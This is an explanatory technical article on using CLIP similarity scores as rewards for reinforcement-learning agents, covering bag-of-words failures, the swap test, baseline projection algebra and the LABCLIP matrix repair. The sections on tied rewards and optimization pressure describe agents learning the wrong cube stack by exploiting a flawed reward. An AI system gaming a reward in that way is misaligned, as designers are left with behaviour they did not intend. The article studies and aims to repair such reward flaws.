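# Repairing contrastive vision-language rewards: baseline projection, hard negatives, task fine-tuning, prompt ensembles and detector checks

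## Contrastive rewards and why they miss how a scene is put together

A contrastive vision-language reward measures how well a camera image matches a sentence, and a learning agent is trained to increase it. Someone who wants a robot arm to stack two coloured blocks can write "a red cube on a blue cube" instead of programming a reward by hand. A pretrained neural network, most often CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, then computes the score. But such scores tend to depend far more on which objects are in the image than on how they are arranged, so an arm that puts a blue cube on a red cube may get just as high a reward.

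### Reward and policy

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step it receives an observation and picks an action, and the rule by which it picks is its policy. A reward function assigns a number to each step. Training changes the policy so as to make the sum of those numbers, the return, as large as possible on average. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, defines the return with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards:

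$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The designer may have a red cube on top in mind, but that wish affects the policy only through the rewards.

Somebody therefore has to supply the rewards. *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) points out that writing a reward function by hand is often infeasible and that learning one from human feedback is expensive. It instead uses CLIP to train a simulated humanoid from one-sentence descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". CLIP is also fast. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) says a CLIP score takes about 5 milliseconds a frame, against about 2 seconds for a method that first has a larger model write a caption. An agent may need millions of scores, which helps explain why CLIP rewards are still used even though much stronger vision-language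 models exist.

### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

CLIP is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so they can be compared. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the internet.

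One training step takes a batch of N pairs; Radford and colleagues used 32,768. The encoders produce image embeddings v₁ to v_N and caption embeddings t₁ to t_N, all scaled to length 1, so that the dot product of an image and a caption is the cosine of the angle between them. Of the N² possible combinations, N are real pairs and the other N² − N are false. Training raises the cosines of the real pairs and lowers those of the false ones. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, write the contrastive loss, the quantity that training makes small, in a form equivalent to this:

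$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(v_i\cdot t_j/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(t_i\cdot v_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(t_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}\right)$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model assigns to image i's true caption among all N captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it assigns to caption i's true image among the N images. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in cosine affect these probabilities. If all cosines were equal, every caption and image would get probability 1/N and the loss would be ln N, about 10.4 at this batch size. The loss approaches 0 as the probabilities of the true pairs approach 1.

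Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned slowly, so they switched to the contrastive objective, the easier problem of predicting which text as a whole belongs to which image. Their pseudocode even lists a continuous bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, as one possible text encoder. The CLIP models that people use have a Transformer instead, which receives the words in order and could represent that order, but how strongly training pushes it to do so depends on the loss.

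### The cosine reward

To get a reward from CLIP, take the cosine between the current image and the goal caption. With f_I for the image encoder, f_T for the text encoder, x(s) for the image of state s and l for the goal caption, the cosine reward is

$$R(s) = \frac{f_I(x(s))\cdot f_T(l)}{\lVert f_I(x(s))\rVert\,\lVert f_T(l)\rVert}$$

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, gives this as the usual definition of a vision-language reward.

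After the arm lets go of a cube, the simulator renders the scene as an image, and the image encoder turns that image into a vector. The text encoder has already turned "a red cube on a blue cube" into another vector, which it needs to do only once for the whole of training. The reward for the step is the dot product of the two vectors after each is divided by its length, a number between −1 and 1 that is calculated without looking up where either cube is. The implementation by Rocamonde and colleagues stores frames as past experience, scores them in batches with CLIP, and passes the scores to an ordinary learning algorithm, which uses them as if the environment had supplied them.

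To see what can go wrong, suppose a crude encoder only counts "red", "blue", "cube" and "on", with one coordinate for each. The goal caption becomes (1, 1, 2, 1), and frames score as follows.

| Frame | Embedding | Cosine reward |
|---|---|---|
| A red cube alone on the table | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.80 |
| Both cubes side by side | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 0.93 |
| Red cube on blue cube | (1, 1, 2, 1) | 1.00 |
| Blue cube on red cube | (1, 1, 2, 1) | 1.00 |

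For much of the task this is a good reward. It rises when the second cube comes into view and again when one cube is on top of the other, but it is the same whichever cube is on top. Researchers call such a representation a bag of words because it keeps the words and drops their order. Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of coordinates without such clear labels. How closely they resemble the crude encoder has to be measured, but there is good reason to expect some resemblance.

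### Why the loss seldom requires word order

Suppose a training batch contains a photograph of a red cube on a blue cube, and the other 32,767 captions describe weddings, second-hand cars and plates of noodles. An encoder that registers only "red", "blue" and "cube" will easily pick the right caption. Word order would matter only if the batch also contained the caption "a blue cube on a red cube".

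Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known version of this argument in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*. People who collect web-scale datasets aim for breadth and don't try to include many images whose captions use similar words but must be told apart. Without such captions, a model can reach a low loss while ignoring word order. Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions in standard retrieval datasets and found that models still matched captions to images nearly as well. Peleg, Singh and Hein (2025), in *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning*, likewise observe that batches rarely contain captions that a model ignoring word order would get wrong. *SuperCLIP* (2025) extends the point to rare concepts in general, which are unlikely to appear together in one batch.

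A caption and its twin rarely share a batch. Suppose the 400 million pairs contain exactly one twin of our caption. If the batches are random, which Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe as standard practice, the two have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of sharing a batch in each pass through the data. Radford and colleagues made 32 passes, so the chance that the two ever share a batch is about 1 in 380. With a thousand twins, our caption would share a batch with one of them two or three times in the whole of training.

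Even when both cube captions appear in the same batch, the loss puts little pressure on the encoders to learn word order. Encoders that ignore word order can at best split the probability evenly between the two captions, so the four loss terms that involve the cubes average ln 2, or 0.69, instead of nearly 0. Averaged over a batch of 32,768, this adds about 0.00004 to the loss.

Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *No Hard Negatives Required*, add that long captions make the shortcut easier, because each extra detail helps to single out the image. The shortcut works less well for a short phrase like "a red couch", since another image in the batch may well contain a couch and something else that is red. They also blame the architecture, because each encoder pools everything it has extracted into one vector, which mixes adjectives and nouns from different parts of the scene. Changing the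 loss function is not enough by itself. SigLIP, a later contrastive model, replaces the multiple-choice question with a separate yes-or-no judgement on each image and caption, but the false captions still come from the same batch, and according to Pham and colleagues that loss alone also yields a bag of words.

None of this proves that CLIP's embeddings lack information about how a scene is arranged. A model can use the shortcut to reduce the contrastive loss but does not have to, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues present their explanation of the cause as a hypothesis.

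### The swap test

The natural way to check is to offer the model the twin that training left out. Take an image of a red cube on a blue cube and compute its cosine with two captions, the true one and the one with the colours exchanged. The model passes if

$$\cos(\text{image},\ \text{“a red cube on a blue cube”}) > \cos(\text{image},\ \text{“a blue cube on a red cube”})$$

This is the swap test. A model's accuracy is the share of images on which it passes, and guessing gives 50%. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) state the test as this kind of inequality in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, and treat nearly equal sides as a sign that the model behaves like a bag of words. The broader property is compositional sensitivity, which is how reliably a score changes when the same words or objects appear in a different arrangement.

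With two cubes, swapping the colours produces the same sentence as swapping the positions, so the example covers both kinds of error. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separate them by swapping attributes in "the crouched cat and the open door" and roles in "the horse is eating the grass".

As evidence about rewards the swap test has a gap that is easy to overlook. It holds the image fixed and compares captions, whereas a reward holds the caption fixed and compares images. Consider these invented cosines:

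| | "a red cube on a blue cube" | "a blue cube on a red cube" |
|---|---|---|
| Image of red on blue | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Image of blue on red | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Both images pass when the scores are compared along the rows. But an agent with the first column's goal gets its rewards from that column, where the wrong stack scores higher. *Winoground* (2022), an early benchmark of this kind, comes closer to testing what a reward needs, because each item has two images and two captions with exactly the same words, and a model has to match them in both directions.

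### What a tied reward does to an agent

Two episodes of equal length may differ only in which cube ends up on top. If their frames earn the same rewards, the episodes have the same return, so training cannot favour the intended one, even if it runs longer or uses a better learning algorithm.

Convenience or luck decides which stack the policy learns to build. Discounting favors the quicker stack. In a worked example from *Reinforcement Learning*, with γ at 0.99 and a single reward of 1 at the end, an episode of 15 steps is worth 0.86 and one of 17 steps is worth 0.84. So if the blue cube lies nearer the gripper and the wrong stack takes two fewer steps, building the wrong stack is the better policy by discounted return, the only standard available.

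An exact tie is the extreme case. Perhaps more often, the correct scene will score slightly higher, but a shadow or the position of the arm can outweigh the difference. The agent's training is a search for high-scoring frames, so it will find such cases if they exist. In *VLM-RM*, a post by the team behind the humanoid experiments, Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023) name robustness to this kind of optimization pressure as the first major open question about these rewards.

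Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, define a false-positive reward as one given for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction. They argue on theoretical grounds that false-positive rewards do more harm than missing rewards. In the cube example, an agent rewarded for putting blue on red must take the stack apart before it can build the right one, so it is further from the goal than the reward indicates. Their analysis assumes that the environment also rewards reaching the true goal. If the cosine reward is the only one, the agent has no reason to take the stack apart.

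### A faulty reward is not goal misgeneralization

An agent can also build the wrong stack after training on a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that it happens despite correct feedback throughout training.

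Suppose the reward for the cube task is computed from the true positions in the simulator and is high only when red is on blue. If the red cube starts on the left in every training episode, the agent may learn to put the left cube on the right one, and will then build the wrong stack when the starting positions are swapped. Computing the reward for the wrong stack can distinguish a faulty reward from misgeneralization. If it is as high as for the right stack, the reward is at fault; if it is low and the agent builds the wrong stack anyway, the agent has misgeneralized. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which classes faulty rewards as goal misspecification, notes that both can occur together.

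CLIP is the agent's reward, and that reward is wrong. This can look like misgeneralization because CLIP's own shortcut worked in training and fails on unusual inputs, but the two problems need different remedies. Langosco and colleagues propose more varied training levels, and varying the starting positions might well correct the agent that learned "left on right", but it would not fix a tied reward.

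### The proposed repairs

The repairs for contrastive rewards therefore change the score. Baseline projection, which Rocamonde and colleagues call goal-baseline regularization, moves the image embedding towards the line through the goal caption and a neutral baseline caption, such as "two cubes on a table", before scoring it. Training on hard negatives adds the missing false captions that differ only slightly from the true one. Task fine-tuning continues the model's training on images and descriptions from the environment where the agent will act. A prompt ensemble averages the embeddings of several wordings of the goal. A contrast prompt describes an unwanted outcome, which the goal caption has to outscore. Detector checks split the goal into predicates, single checkable statements such as "the red cube is above the blue cube", and test each against the objects and positions that an object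 detector finds in the image.

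## What projecting onto the goal-minus-baseline direction does to the reward

Baseline projection changes the formula that turns CLIP's embeddings into a reward, without changing CLIP itself. The designer also writes a baseline caption, which describes the setting without the goal. Rocamonde and colleagues paired the goal "pole vertically upright on top of the cart" with the baseline "pole and cart", and used "a humanoid robot" as the baseline for all eight of their humanoid tasks. The direction from the baseline caption's embedding to the goal caption's should represent what the goal adds to the scene, so a reward measured along it should depend less on the floor, the lighting and the camera. We can largely work out from the formula, without training an agent, what this can do for the two stacks of cubes.

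### The definition

Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal caption, the baseline caption and the current image, each scaled to length 1. Let L be the straight line through the points b and g. Definition 1 of Rocamonde and colleagues sets the reward to

$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L s + (1-\alpha)\,s - g\rVert^2$$

Here proj_L s is the point on L closest to the image embedding s. The strength α, from 0 to 1, sets how far s moves towards that point before scoring. The reward is 1 minus half the squared distance between the moved embedding and the goal caption's embedding.

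Rocamonde and colleagues describe the formula at α = 0, where it reduces to the cosine reward, and at α = 1, where it removes everything perpendicular to g − b. The rest is derived here from their definition.

Write D² for ‖g − b‖², the squared distance between the two captions. For unit vectors this equals 2 − 2 g·b, so captions with similar embeddings have a small D². Let t be the position of the projected image on L, with t = 0 at the baseline caption and t = 1 at the goal caption. Then

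$$t = \frac{(s-b)\cdot(g-b)}{D^2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s\cdot g - s\cdot b}{D^2}$$

An image that matches both captions equally well sits halfway along, at t = ½. Let r be the part of s that lies off the line, so that s = b + t(g − b) + r, with r perpendicular to g − b. Moving the image towards the line shrinks r by the factor 1 − α and leaves t alone. By Pythagoras, the reward becomes

$$R_\alpha(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-t)^2D^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\lVert r\rVert^2\right]$$

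At α = 0, the bracket is the whole squared distance from s to g, 2 − 2 s·g, so the reward is the cosine reward s·g. At α = 1, the second term vanishes and the reward depends only on t. While t is below 1, the reward rises with t, and because D² is the same for every image, it ranks states by s·g − s·b. Above t = 1, the reward falls as t increases, because the image is then past the goal caption along this direction.

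For the values in between, note that ‖r‖² is what remains of the squared distance to g after subtracting the part along the line: 2 − 2 s·g − (1 − t)²D². Putting this into the formula gives

$$R_\alpha(s) = (1-\alpha)^2\,(s\cdot g) + \left[1-(1-\alpha)^2\right]R_1(s)$$

So the reward at any strength α is a weighted average of the cosine reward and the fully projected reward R₁. At α = 0.5, R₁ already has three quarters of the weight. Because t depends only on s·g and s·b, these two numbers determine the reward at every α.

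### What the subtraction removes

Suppose a brighter lamp raises an image's cosine with both captions by 0.02. The cosine reward rises by 0.02 although the agent has achieved nothing. The difference s·g − s·b doesn't change, so R₁ doesn't either.

Such disturbances probably matter. According to *ReCAST* (2026), a paper on training image generators with rewards, CLIP-style encoders put images and texts in separate cones, and the cosines between them fall in a narrow positive band. An image embedding is therefore far from every caption, including a true one. Most of that distance is perpendicular to the line between the goal and baseline captions, and a small percentage change in the perpendicular part can outweigh real movement towards the goal.

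The difference of two caption scores also appears independently in other work. *Constrained Look-ahead Guidance for Interference-Aware Flow Editing* (2026) offers it as a reward for image editing, where the subtracted score is for a description of the original picture. The paper recommends this reward when similarity to the target description alone doesn't push the edit far enough from the original.

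In robotics, Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, compared the change in the image since the start of the episode with the change from an initial description to a goal description. If one compares the two changes by dot product, the result is

$$(s-s_0)\cdot(g-b) = (s\cdot g - s\cdot b) - (s_0\cdot g - s_0\cdot b)$$

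where s₀ is the starting image. The last bracket is constant within an episode, so the ranking of its states is again the ranking by s·g − s·b. Cui and colleagues used cosine similarity or Euclidean distance instead of the dot product, so their scores can rank states somewhat differently. Nor should one expect the subtraction to clean up everything. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, plotted scores from this method and two others over expert robot episodes and found them highly noisy.

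Subtracting the baseline can also remove a useful hint about how to begin the task. With the crude word-counting encoder and the baseline caption "a red cube and a blue cube", a red cube alone earns 0.94 at α = 1, up from 0.80 under the cosine reward. The two cubes side by side still earn 0.93, and either stack still earns 1.00. Bringing the second cube into view raised the cosine reward by 0.13 but now lowers the reward by 0.01, because that step improves the match with the baseline caption at least as much as the match with the goal.

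### A worked example where projection corrects the order

The following numbers are illustrative. Let g·b = 0.90, so that D² = 0.20, and compare two states:

- In the goal state, the image has a cosine of 0.30 with the goal caption and 0.28 with the baseline caption.
- In a wrong but better-lit state, the cosines are 0.31 and 0.30.

Real scores are about this size. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) compared captions using a CLIP-style text encoder on four benchmarks of long captions. The average cosine was 0.84 to 0.88 between two captions and 0.92 to 0.94 between a caption and the one most similar to it. For images against captions, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a median cosine of 0.303 for true captions and 0.294 for slightly falsified ones, over 22,000 pairs. A CLIP reward therefore has to rely on differences of about 0.01. In 43% of those pairs, the falsified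 words come after CLIP's input limit, so the gap would be wider if CLIP had processed them all.

Under the cosine reward the wrong state wins, 0.31 to 0.30. For R₁ the positions on the line are

$$t_{\text{goal}} = 0.5 + \frac{0.02}{0.20} = 0.60, \qquad t_{\text{wrong}} = 0.5 + \frac{0.01}{0.20} = 0.55$$

and the rewards are 1 − ½ · 0.40² · 0.20 = 0.984 and 1 − ½ · 0.45² · 0.20 ≈ 0.980. The goal state now wins. The table gives the rewards at strengths in between.

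| α | Goal state | Wrong, better-lit state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| 0.25 | 0.599 | 0.603 |
| 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.812 |
| 0.8 | 0.957 | 0.953 |
| 1 | 0.984 | 0.980 |

The goal state's reward overtakes the wrong state's at α ≈ 0.45. Each state's squared distance to the goal caption has a part along the line and a part off it. The goal state is closer along the line (0.032 against 0.041), but the wrong state is closer off it (1.340 against 1.368). The off-line parts are more than thirty times as large, so a difference of about 2% between them determines which state gets the higher cosine reward. Increasing α shrinks that difference until the initially smaller but more relevant difference along the line outweighs it.

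The gap at α = 1 is only 0.004, less than half the size of the gap it replaced. That need not matter much, since multiplying all rewards by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged. But if an algorithm combines the reward with another bonus, such as one for exploration, the rewards may need rescaling for the gap to affect what it learns.

Overshooting isn't a worry with these captions, because the two scores would have to differ by more than D²/2 = 0.10, five times the difference at the goal state.

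### Two stacks with the same scores

Now suppose the goal caption is "a red cube on a blue cube", the baseline caption is "two cubes on a table", and g·b is still 0.90. Suppose also that the correct stack and the stack with the cubes swapped each have a cosine of 0.30 with the goal caption and 0.28 with the baseline caption.

Both images then have t = 0.60 and ‖r‖² = 1.368. Their reward is 0.300 at α = 0, 0.813 at α = 0.5 and 0.984 at α = 1. No value of α gives them different rewards, because the reward depends on the image only through two scores, and the images have the same value for each.

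This can happen even when the two image embeddings differ. Their off-line parts have equal length but can point in quite different directions, and a classifier given the whole vectors might easily tell the stacks apart. The formula uses only the length of the off-line parts. If the image encoder encodes which cube is on top in a direction that neither caption picks out, the projection discards that information at α = 1, and lowering α doesn't recover it.

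Suppose that, instead of tying, the correct stack scores 0.302 against the goal caption and the swapped stack 0.300, with both still at 0.280 against the baseline. The correct stack's reward is then higher by 0.002 at α = 0 and by about 0.0008 at α = 1. Projection hasn't made the model any more sensitive to the order of the cubes, but it can still help the agent. If a shadow lowers both of the correct stack's scores by 0.01, the cosine reward ranks the swapped stack higher, while R₁ still ranks the correct one higher. Projection can therefore protect a small existing lead against disturbances that affect both scores alike, but not against those that affect only the goal score.

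*DriveMind* (2025), a paper on rewards for autonomous driving, similarly argues that baseline projection may reward ambiguous or unsafe states that partly match the target, because the method has no description of what to avoid. For example, a blue cube on a red cube matches most of the description "a red cube on a blue cube". The obvious response is to add the unwanted outcome to the formula.

### The swapped caption as baseline

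Nothing in the algebra requires a neutral baseline. Let it be the swapped caption g′, "a blue cube on a red cube". At α = 1, and as long as t stays below 1, the reward then ranks states by

$$s\cdot g - s\cdot g'$$

The model passes the swap test on an image of the correct stack exactly when this quantity is positive, and on an image of the swapped stack, whose true caption is g′, when it is negative. When g is the true caption, Lo (2026) calls this quantity the binding margin in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, a theoretical study of models such as CLIP.

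This choice of baseline can correct a ranking error in the cosine reward. In the earlier invented example, the model passed the swap test on both images, but the cosine reward preferred the wrong stack. The cosines with g and g′ were 0.30 and 0.28 for the correct stack, and 0.31 and 0.33 for the wrong one. If g·g′ = 0.98, then D² = 0.04, which gives t = 1 for the correct stack and t = 0 for the wrong one. Their rewards at α = 1 are 1.00 and 0.98. The correct stack now scores higher because the subtraction removes the wrong stack's general advantage of matching both captions better.

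More generally, if the model passes on both images, the correct stack gets the higher reward at α = 1, unless its margin is so large (above D²) that overshooting reverses the order. If the model fails on both, the swapped stack normally gets the higher reward, and the agent learns the opposite of what the designer wanted. If it passes on one and fails on the other, the outcome depends on which image has the larger s·g − s·g′. A fixed bias towards one of the captions doesn't affect this comparison, since it adds the same amount to the difference for both images. But the image embeddings must already respond to the difference between the captions. The projection helps only as far as the model can already pass the test, and if the model performs at chance, the reward ranks the images no better than chance.

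Lo proves that the margin can never exceed ‖g − g′‖, the distance between the two caption embeddings, whatever the image encoder does. If the text encoder doesn't encode which colour goes with which cube, both captions get the same embedding and the margin is zero for every image. The projection is then undefined, because two identical points don't determine a line.

Actual text encoders keep such captions apart, but often not by much. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) changed one spatial relation in a caption, such as "on" to "beneath", and found an average cosine of 0.992 between CLIP's text states before and after. When they changed a colour, it was 0.943. Their captions run to as many as five sentences, so the unchanged sentences account for some of this similarity, and they replaced one word, whereas the cube captions swap two. As a rough guide, though, a cosine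 of 0.992 would mean D² = 0.016 and a ceiling of about 0.13 on the margin, well above the hundredths in the examples. A margin of 0.01 would be about 8% of that ceiling, which means that the image embedding is nearly perpendicular to the direction from one caption to the other.

Lo's measurements suggest that caption distance still matters in practice. Across 14 models, the average distance between true and false captions had a 0.99 correlation with accuracy on the different parts of SugarCrepe, a benchmark of captions with small errors. Swaps had the lowest accuracy. This is a problem for the swapped-caption baseline, because its two captions lie closest together for the errors it is meant to catch.

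A driving framework called *VLM-RL* (2024) comes close to the same reward by another route. It pays half of the cosine with a wanted description minus half of the cosine with an unwanted one. Expanding R₁ with the unwanted caption as baseline gives

$$R_1 = 1 - \frac{D^2}{8} + \frac{s\cdot g - s\cdot g'}{2} - \frac{(s\cdot g - s\cdot g')^2}{2D^2}$$

so the two differ by a constant and a quadratic term that penalises overshooting. *VLM-RL* includes a theorem that optimizing its reward leads to the desired driving behaviour. The theorem assumes that the embeddings accurately capture the content of images and descriptions. For the cubes, that assumption is the whole question.

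The difference between "red on blue" and "blue on red" also carries little information about whether the cubes are stacked. Two cubes lying on the table may match both captions equally badly, which in the example gives t = ½ and a reward of 0.995. Moving one cube towards the other doesn't change the reward until one colour is above the other, so an agent rewarded at α = 1 would have to find the stack largely by accident.

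### Why α is a setting to tune

If g − b contained everything relevant to the goal and nothing else, α = 1 would be the natural choice. Rocamonde and colleagues say they cannot be sure the direction captures all the relevant information, so they treat α as a hyperparameter, chosen by trying several values. They report that most intermediate values did better than either 0 or 1.

The weighted average shows that lowering α restores only a share of the cosine with the goal caption, not everything else in the image embedding. This can be useful. In the crude-encoder example, it would again reward the agent for bringing the second cube into view. With a swapped-caption baseline, it could reward stacking itself, leaving R₁ to favour the right colours. But it also brings back the sensitivity to lighting. How far the designer should lower α depends on the captions, the camera and the task, and the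 formula can't be used to work this out in advance.

Trying several values requires a way to judge them, such as a true reward or images that people have labelled. This requirement removes part of the convenience that made CLIP rewards attractive. With the tied stacks, the failure would show up in a comparison with the labels, but tuning would not fix it.

*MARVL* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a method for training simulated robot arms, uses the same kind of projection with α fixed at 0.8. Zhou and colleagues prove that the projection multiplies the part of the embedding off the chosen direction by 1 − α and so improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of 1/(1 − α)², or 25 when α is 0.8. The proof counts everything off that direction as noise. Whether that is true of the stack's arrangement depends on the direction, so it matters for the cubes that *MARVL* uses a different direction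 for images. It projects the text along the step from the baseline caption to the goal caption, but the image along the step from a starting image to an image of the goal.

Their reward is therefore not subject to the two-score limit. If the goal image shows the red cube on the blue one and the image encoder encodes that order, two stacks that get the same scores against both captions can still have different positions along the image direction. This method requires a goal image. Zhou and colleagues collected theirs by hand and also used an image model to generate them from written subgoals. For this task, the model would have to put the right cube on top.

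## Is the missing information absent from the embeddings or lost in matching them?

A contrastive model can fail the swap test because its encoders discard which colour belongs to which object. It can also fail because each encoder keeps that information but stores it in directions the other doesn't use, so the cosine between image and caption doesn't reflect it. The first failure calls for retraining the encoders, while a small correction applied to their embeddings might repair the second.

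Koishigarina and colleagues investigated this question using three sets of computer-generated images, with two objects in each image. CLEVR has cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. PUG:SPAR has pairs of animals in which the blue animal is always on the left and the red one on the right. The researchers made PUG:SPARE to break the link between colour and position, with twelve kinds of animal in eight colours on either side. Given caption pairs like "yellow sphere and red cube" and "red sphere and yellow cube", CLIP passed the swap test on 58% of test images on CLEVR, 53% on PUG:SPAR and 50% on PUG:SPARE, little or no better than chance.

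### What linear probes find in each embedding

A linear probe is a classifier that computes one weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates for each possible answer and picks the answer with the largest sum. Training sets the weights and leaves the encoder frozen, so a probe can only use what the embedding already contains. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of object and each encoder. For instance, the image probe for cubes predicted the cube's colour from an image embedding. The training and test images shared no combination of two coloured objects.

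| | CLEVR | PUG:SPAR | PUG:SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap test, image against captions | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Probe on image embeddings | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Probe on text embeddings | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Guessing the colour | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

So each embedding on its own encodes which object has which colour, but that information is lost when the embeddings are compared. PUG:SPAR is the weakest evidence for this, because a probe can predict an animal's colour from the side of the picture it is on.

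High probe accuracy can mislead, since a large network may preserve a lot about its input whatever it has learned. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders from random weights to list the colours in a CLEVR scene without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 0.66 for images and 0.85 for text. CLIP's image result is well above its control, but its text result is weaker evidence than it seems. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) probed untrained networks. Those probes ranked both objects in the scene above all absent ones for 71% of images and 60% of texts, compared with at least 88% and 100% for CLIP. These controls matter more for claims about what CLIP has learned than for a repair, which can use the information wherever it comes from.

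Probes recover less information from the image embedding when scenes are crowded. As the number of objects in CLEVR scenes rose from two to ten, image probe scores fell from about 0.9 to around 0.6, while text probe scores stayed above 0.8.

Clutter was less of a problem in a visual search test. The images contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of them also contained one red sphere. Other objects shared its colour or its shape, so only the combination distinguished it. Linear classifiers on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere with over 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. On the same task, CLIP performed at chance when choosing between a caption that mentioned a red sphere and one that didn't. A classifier trained to detect one known combination apparently handles clutter much better than probes that must identify every object's colour.

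Koishigarina and colleagues also compared the probes' weights. If both encoders stored "the cube is red" in the same direction, the image probe and the text probe would have similar weights. Their cosine similarity was only 0.20 on CLEVR, 0.18 on PUG:SPAR and 0.09 on PUG:SPARE.

### LABCLIP: one matrix between the encoders

If the directions differ, perhaps a matrix can turn one set into the other. Koishigarina and colleagues' repair, LABCLIP, multiplies the text embedding by a square matrix A before the comparison:

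$$\text{score}(x, l) = f_I(x)\cdot A\,f_T(l)$$

Training goes as follows.

1. Run the frozen encoders once over the training images and captions, and store the embeddings.
2. Give each caption a false twin, such as "blue cube and red sphere" for "red cube and blue sphere". Captions of real photographs don't follow a template, so there the method shuffles nouns and adjectives, as in NegCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained on such captions.
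3. Start with A as the identity matrix, which leaves CLIP's scores unchanged.
4. For a batch of B images, compute the scores with all B true captions and all B false ones, and adjust A to lower the contrastive loss.

For the larger CLIP model in these experiments, A has about 590,000 entries, while the encoders have 428 million weights. Swap-test accuracy on new combinations rose to 0.95 on CLEVR, 0.97 on PUG:SPAR and 0.94 on PUG:SPARE. The cosines between image and text probe weights rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. Most of CLIP's failure on these images therefore came from how it matches the embeddings.

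The gains on photographs are smaller. The next table gives results for a smaller CLIP model, with A trained on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced the ARO benchmark along with their bag-of-words argument. The last three rows are ordinary image classification without further training.

| Test | CLIP | LABCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 0.63 | 0.69 |
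| ARO, relations | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| ARO, word order (Flickr captions) | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| ARO, word order (COCO captions) | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| SugarCrepe, added detail | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| SugarCrepe, replaced word | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The false captions account for only part of the improvement. When Koishigarina and colleagues left them out, accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped words still rose to 0.69, an increase more than half as large as the full gain. On ARO the false captions were essential, and without them accuracy on the COCO word-order test fell to 0.32, below that of unmodified CLIP.

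On CLEVR, accuracy was 0.95 with or without the hard negatives. This fits the explanation that CLIP learns its shortcut because it sees too few twins in training. CLEVR has only 192 combinations of two coloured objects, so a random batch of a thousand images already contains about five hard negatives for any given scene, each showing its twin.

Classification accuracy on ImageNet falls by ten percentage points. When A is trained on CC3M, a broader collection of web images, accuracy falls by five points, but the gains on swapped words are smaller too. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest a trade-off between recognising single objects and binding attributes to them. The lower accuracy might hurt an agent's performance early in an episode, when a useful reward has to reflect which objects are in view. The image embeddings don't change, so any classifier already trained on them works as before.

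### A trained matrix and an untrained direction

For a single goal g, the vector Ag is fixed, so the LABCLIP score is a linear probe: a weighted sum of the image embedding's coordinates, with weights that come from the caption. Baseline projection at α = 1 also ranks images by a weighted sum, with g − b as the weights, as long as no image's projection overshoots the goal.

With the swapped caption g′ as baseline, the two methods differ only by the matrix:

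$$s\cdot(g-g') \qquad\text{against}\qquad s\cdot A(g-g')$$

The low cosines between probe weights suggest that the left-hand score does so badly because the captions differ along one direction and the images along another, nearly perpendicular to it. Baseline projection uses only the captions, so it can't find the images' direction. LABCLIP can learn from its training images how to turn the caption difference toward that direction. It also changes Lo's upper bound on the margin from the length of g − g′ to the length of A(g − g′), which training can increase. But no matrix can separate the two captions if the text encoder gives them the same embedding.

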